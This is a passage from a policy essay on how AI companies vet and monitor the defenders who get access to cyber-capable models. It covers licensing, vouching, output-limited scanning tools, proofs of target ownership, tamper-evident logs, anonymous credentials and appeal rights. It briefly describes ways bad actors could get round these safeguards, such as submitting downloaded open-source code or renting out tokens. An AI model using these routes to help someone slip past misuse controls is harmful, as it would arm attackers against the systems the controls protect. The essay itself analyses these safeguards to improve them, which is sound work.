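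A government could check criminal and intelligence records, which might reveal that a tester's client is a front for a ransomware gang. Singapore has required anyone selling penetration tests, including freelancers, to have a licence since 2022, and rejected applicants can appeal to a minister. But a Singaporean licence doesn't help a bug hunter in Nairobi, who would need a licensing body that American companies trusted. Governments also want exploits for themselves, and the US National Security Agency kept a Windows exploit secret for years. The June order against Anthropic also showed how bluntly a government can use control over access.

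Professional bodies are better at judging skill. CREST accredits testing firms and examines individual testers. FIRST, the forum of incident response teams, asks existing members to sponsor each new team. Anthropic already accepts CREST accreditation and full FIRST membership as evidence. However, CREST depends on the firms it judges. In 2020, leaked documents suggested that NCC Group, a large member firm, had shared notes on past CREST exams with its staff, and CREST opened an investigation. International bodies also have to follow governments' rules. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls, and it suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022.

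Vouching helps talented beginners, but one person can pose as many people. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a proof by the computer scientist John Douceur that fake identities are always possible in a system without a central authority. So somebody still has to check that each member is a different person.

Real people can also vouch for accomplices. If every new member could vouch for two more, one impostor could bring in 62 people in five rounds. A programme could slow this by removing members whose recruits misuse the model. But members would then hesitate to vouch for strangers, who most need someone to vouch for them.

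Dividing the work would make sense. AI companies should keep the power to suspend accounts, because they see misuse first. Professional bodies and bounty platforms could judge skill, and an independent panel could hear appeals. OpenAI has proposed a small step in this direction. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, its plan includes working through trusted intermediaries such as industry bodies and security service providers.

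### Choosing winners in the security industry

Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that they now also compete on access to models, and that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Forrester's *Project Glasswing* calls Anthropic the most important partner for every security company, at least until a rival releases a comparable model. By July, firms without access were looking for substitutes, including open-source models and AI agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Model Fight Spurs Industry to Hedge AI Defensive Bets* (2026).

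Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured what happened after Anthropic chose its first partners. He compared 13 organisations that had Mythos Preview, including Anthropic, with Chinese technology firms that couldn't get it. Relative to the Chinese firms, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

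Anthropic's choice also affected outside researchers, who had no access. Those who had worked only on the chosen firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. The choice therefore seems to have changed where they looked for flaws without driving them out of the field. This may have benefited the other companies, though researchers who had to learn unfamiliar code may have earned less for a while.

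The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic picked large firms that were well able to use the model, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. The benefit to the public is also uncertain. Attackers exploited as many of the chosen firms' flaws within a month of disclosure as before. The share they exploited fell by about two thirds, but only because the firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws.

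Both companies reply that they want many more defenders to have access. Anthropic wrote in August that its goal had always been to reach as many as it safely could. OpenAI says it wants its tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI has also argued against giving such models only to a few selected organisations.

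Events partly support them, since Anthropic went from eleven outside partners to open applications in six months. But admitting more people doesn't answer the objection that the seller chooses them. Competition does more to limit that power. A firm that Anthropic refuses can now run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. There is no such substitute for OpenAI's Astra models.

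### Schneier's call for outside checks

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the computer security researcher David Lie criticised the first Mythos release in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 17 April 2026). They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected that a private company was deciding by itself which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that people harmed by its mistakes would have had no say.

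They also thought Anthropic had published too little for outsiders to judge its decision. The company reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating 89% of the time. It did not report how many false alarms the model had produced before anyone filtered the results. Skilled people have to sort through false alarms, so a model that raises thousands of them is less useful to both attackers and defenders.

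Schneier and Lie expected the model to work best on widely used software, which resembles its training data, and worse on medical devices, industrial equipment and regional banks' systems. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could make up for the model's weaknesses there, while Anthropic's engineers might not know enough to find the same flaws first. That is a good reason to give access to specialists outside the big software companies.

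They called for independent audits coordinated across countries, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) supports part of their case, warning that if a model is closed, others may be unable to reproduce its defensive results.

Wider access also creates risks that Schneier and Lie don't discuss. For example, a professor with access might share it with a dozen students. Funding access for a few laboratories with good account security would limit this risk while still letting outsiders test the companies' claims.

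Anthropic has since published more figures, including the share of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed. OpenAI and Anthropic also subsidise some defenders, but neither designed its scheme to pay academics to check the company's claims.

### Limiting what the user receives

Anthropic supports output-limited tools, arguing that someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to steer the model towards writing an exploit.

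Claude Security lets customers on an Enterprise plan have their code scanned by Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. The customer selects some code, and Mythos 5 scans it in the background. For each flaw, the customer gets the type, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve before it is applied. Customers who want help with the repair use whichever models they already have. Other security companies are building Mythos 5 into their own products on the same principle.

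These tools help companies whose developers know their own code but have no security credentials. They can't support a penetration test or a bug bounty hunter who needs a working exploit to prove that a crash is dangerous.

Even if a tool only lists serious, unrepaired flaws, a criminal could use that list to write exploits with another model. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for "code you own", but anyone can download an open-source program and submit a copy. The August announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic would detect this.

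### Proving control over the target

A tester who can prove that a system's owner has agreed to a test has less need to prove who she is. Website owners already go through a similar check to get security certificates. The certificate issuer gives the applicant a random code to place on the site or in its domain settings, which a stranger normally couldn't do.

Anthropic uses this kind of check when customers apply through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts. They have to run a command that shows they administer the account where they will use Claude. This doesn't prove that they control the systems they want to attack, but an AI company could ask for the same kind of proof about those systems.

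*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes how software could enforce permission throughout a test. A signed digital permit lists the systems covered, the most intrusive action allowed, the dates and the person running the test. The software checks every action against the permit before carrying it out, and nobody can widen the permit during the test. If the systems' owner signed the permit, an AI company could check permission for each job, which it can't do by vetting a tester once.

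Some clients wouldn't want an AI company to know that they are being tested. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose using a mathematical proof to show that a request meets a set of rules without revealing the private facts behind it. So far, they have built only a proof of concept.

Target proofs would help freelancers, foreign testers and new firms, but they are much less useful for research on software that anyone can install. A criminal can install a popular web server on his own laptop and prove that he controls the laptop, and an exploit that works there will work on other people's servers too. An attacker who has already broken into a website may also be able to place the code used to prove ownership. Target proofs also fall short for spyware investigators, who can get permission to examine a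 victim's phone but not the spyware company's servers.

An AI company could review security research projects. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests asking users for a statement of intended use, much as many universities review plans for dual-use research. This would suit a laboratory planning a year of work better than a bug hunter who has just seen a crash and doesn't yet know what caused it.

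### Watching members more closely

An AI company could also ask people for less evidence before giving them access, then monitor them more closely. This would mainly help newcomers, who could start with low-risk work and earn wider access. Wybitul suggests that when a filter gives an uncertain result for a request, the company could let the model answer but keep a more detailed log and review the answer for safety before the user receives it.

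Monitoring produces many false alarms because so few members are hostile. In the earlier example, the first check admitted 9,405 honest people and ten hostile ones. If monitoring flagged 90% of the hostile members and only 1% of the honest ones, it would flag nine hostile people and about 94 honest ones. A person should therefore review each flagged account before the company closes it.

Monitoring also comes too late when a single answer, such as a working exploit, is enough to cause the damage. And it is poorly suited to confidential work, such as a reporter examining a source's phone.

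A tamper-evident log could reduce the privacy problem. Software gives each entry in the log a digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)*

Here *rᵢ* is the new entry, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, and *H* is a function that turns the two into a short code. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so an outsider has to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. A newsroom could keep its prompts on its own computers and send the AI company only the fingerprints. If someone complained, the newsroom could show the relevant log to an investigator, who could tell whether anyone had edited it. But the AI company could not spot misuse as it happened.

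Companies can also make members pay for misuse. Under OpenAI's programme terms, a customer must cover third-party claims caused by misuse of its approved credentials, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. This gives a bank a good reason to supervise its staff, but a criminal won't pay. If the clause also covers a thief who uses a stolen account, one incident could bankrupt a four-person firm.

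### Proving one fact without giving a name

A researcher who works under a pseudonym may not want to tell an AI company her name. Digital credentials can let her prove that she is qualified without doing so. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a system in which a trusted issuer signs facts about a person, who can then prove just one of them, such as being over 18.

Porcelli proposes a simpler version for websites that only need to check that a visitor is a person. The visitor proves to an issuer that they hold a state identity credential and receives a limited number of anonymous tokens, which websites accept. A bounty platform that already checks passports could use the same method to issue tokens showing that the holder is a verified researcher.

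The method depends on a blind signature, in which the issuer signs something without seeing it. The issuer has a public number *e* and a secret number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number. (All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a very large number.) In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The researcher shows the platform her passport and her bounty record, and the platform confirms that she qualifies.
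2. Her computer picks a random serial number *m* and a random mask *r*, and sends the platform *m × rᵉ*. The platform can't work out *m* from this.
3. The platform signs what it received by raising it to the power *d*, which gives *mᵈ × r*, and sends back the result.
4. Her computer divides by *r*. This leaves *mᵈ*, the platform's signature on a serial number it has never seen.
5. She gives *m* and *mᵈ* to the AI company, which raises *mᵈ* to the power *e*. If the result is *m*, the signature is genuine. The company also checks that nobody has used that serial number before.

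The AI company learns that the platform has verified this user, but not who she is. The platform knows who she is but can't recognise her token later, even if the AI company shares it.

In practice, she could still give herself away. If she collected a token at 9:00 and opened an account at 9:01, the two companies could compare their records and guess that she was the same person. Her internet address might also identify her, and so might her bank card, because Anthropic and OpenAI both require individuals to have a paid plan.

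Anonymity also makes misuse harder to punish. Porcelli acknowledges that people could rent out their tokens and that the system couldn't detect it. A banned user could return with a new token, although a platform that issued each person only one token a year would make them wait. These weaknesses make anonymous credentials more suitable for defensive work, such as malware analysis, than for writing exploits, where investigators may need to find the person responsible.

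The method would help pseudonymous researchers and journalists. It could also help people whose identity documents Persona's software can't read, if an issuer in their own country could check the documents. EU countries are due to offer residents digital identity wallets by December 2026. These could make the first step easier, but most bounty hunters live outside the EU.

### What a fair procedure would require

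As long as AI companies make the decisions, applicants need some protection against mistakes. The table compares the two programmes with five basic requirements.

| Requirement | Anthropic, 2 December 2026 | OpenAI, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Detailed lists of evidence, but no longer a list of reasons for refusal | General factors, without the evidence needed |
| Reasons for each refusal | Not promised | Support staff can't explain the result |
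| Appeal to a person | None described | Support staff can't overrule the result |
| Time limits | Targets for most applications, none for Specialized Access | None stated |
| Refusal statistics by country and applicant type | Not published | Not published |

Anthropic does better on criteria and time limits, although its time limits are only targets. It also gives applicants a lower tier, if they qualify, while considering them for a higher one.

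A company has some reason not to explain refusals in detail, because an impostor could use the explanation to improve their next application. It could still tell applicants whether the problem was an unreadable document, an unsupported country, missing evidence or a security concern. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons, or how to get them, even though fraudsters apply for loans too. Knowing the type of problem would have helped the OpenAI applicants who were told only that they either couldn't be verified or were ineligible.

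Anthropic and OpenAI both let current members report requests that the safeguards have wrongly blocked. An applicant who is refused entry, however, can at best apply again and have the same company decide.

EU data protection law may require more than this. It gives people a right to human review of some decisions that computers make alone and that significantly affect them. It is uncertain whether refusing someone access to an AI model has a significant enough effect, or whether OpenAI's decisions are fully automatic.

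Refusal statistics could show whether refusal rates differ between countries, or between banks and small firms. For countries with very few applicants, the companies could publish regional totals to avoid identifying anyone. Different refusal rates wouldn't prove unfair treatment, though, because one group might send weaker evidence.

Test applications would give a clearer answer. Researchers have used a similar test on DNA suppliers, many of which screen customers and orders to keep dangerous viruses from people who might misuse them. In 2023, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Reading the suppliers' written policies wouldn't have revealed this. With an AI company's consent, an auditor could send it fake applications and count how many it approves. The auditor could also send pairs of honest applications that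 differ only in the applicant's country. If reviewers regularly accepted the British version and refused the Kenyan one, the country would be the likely reason.
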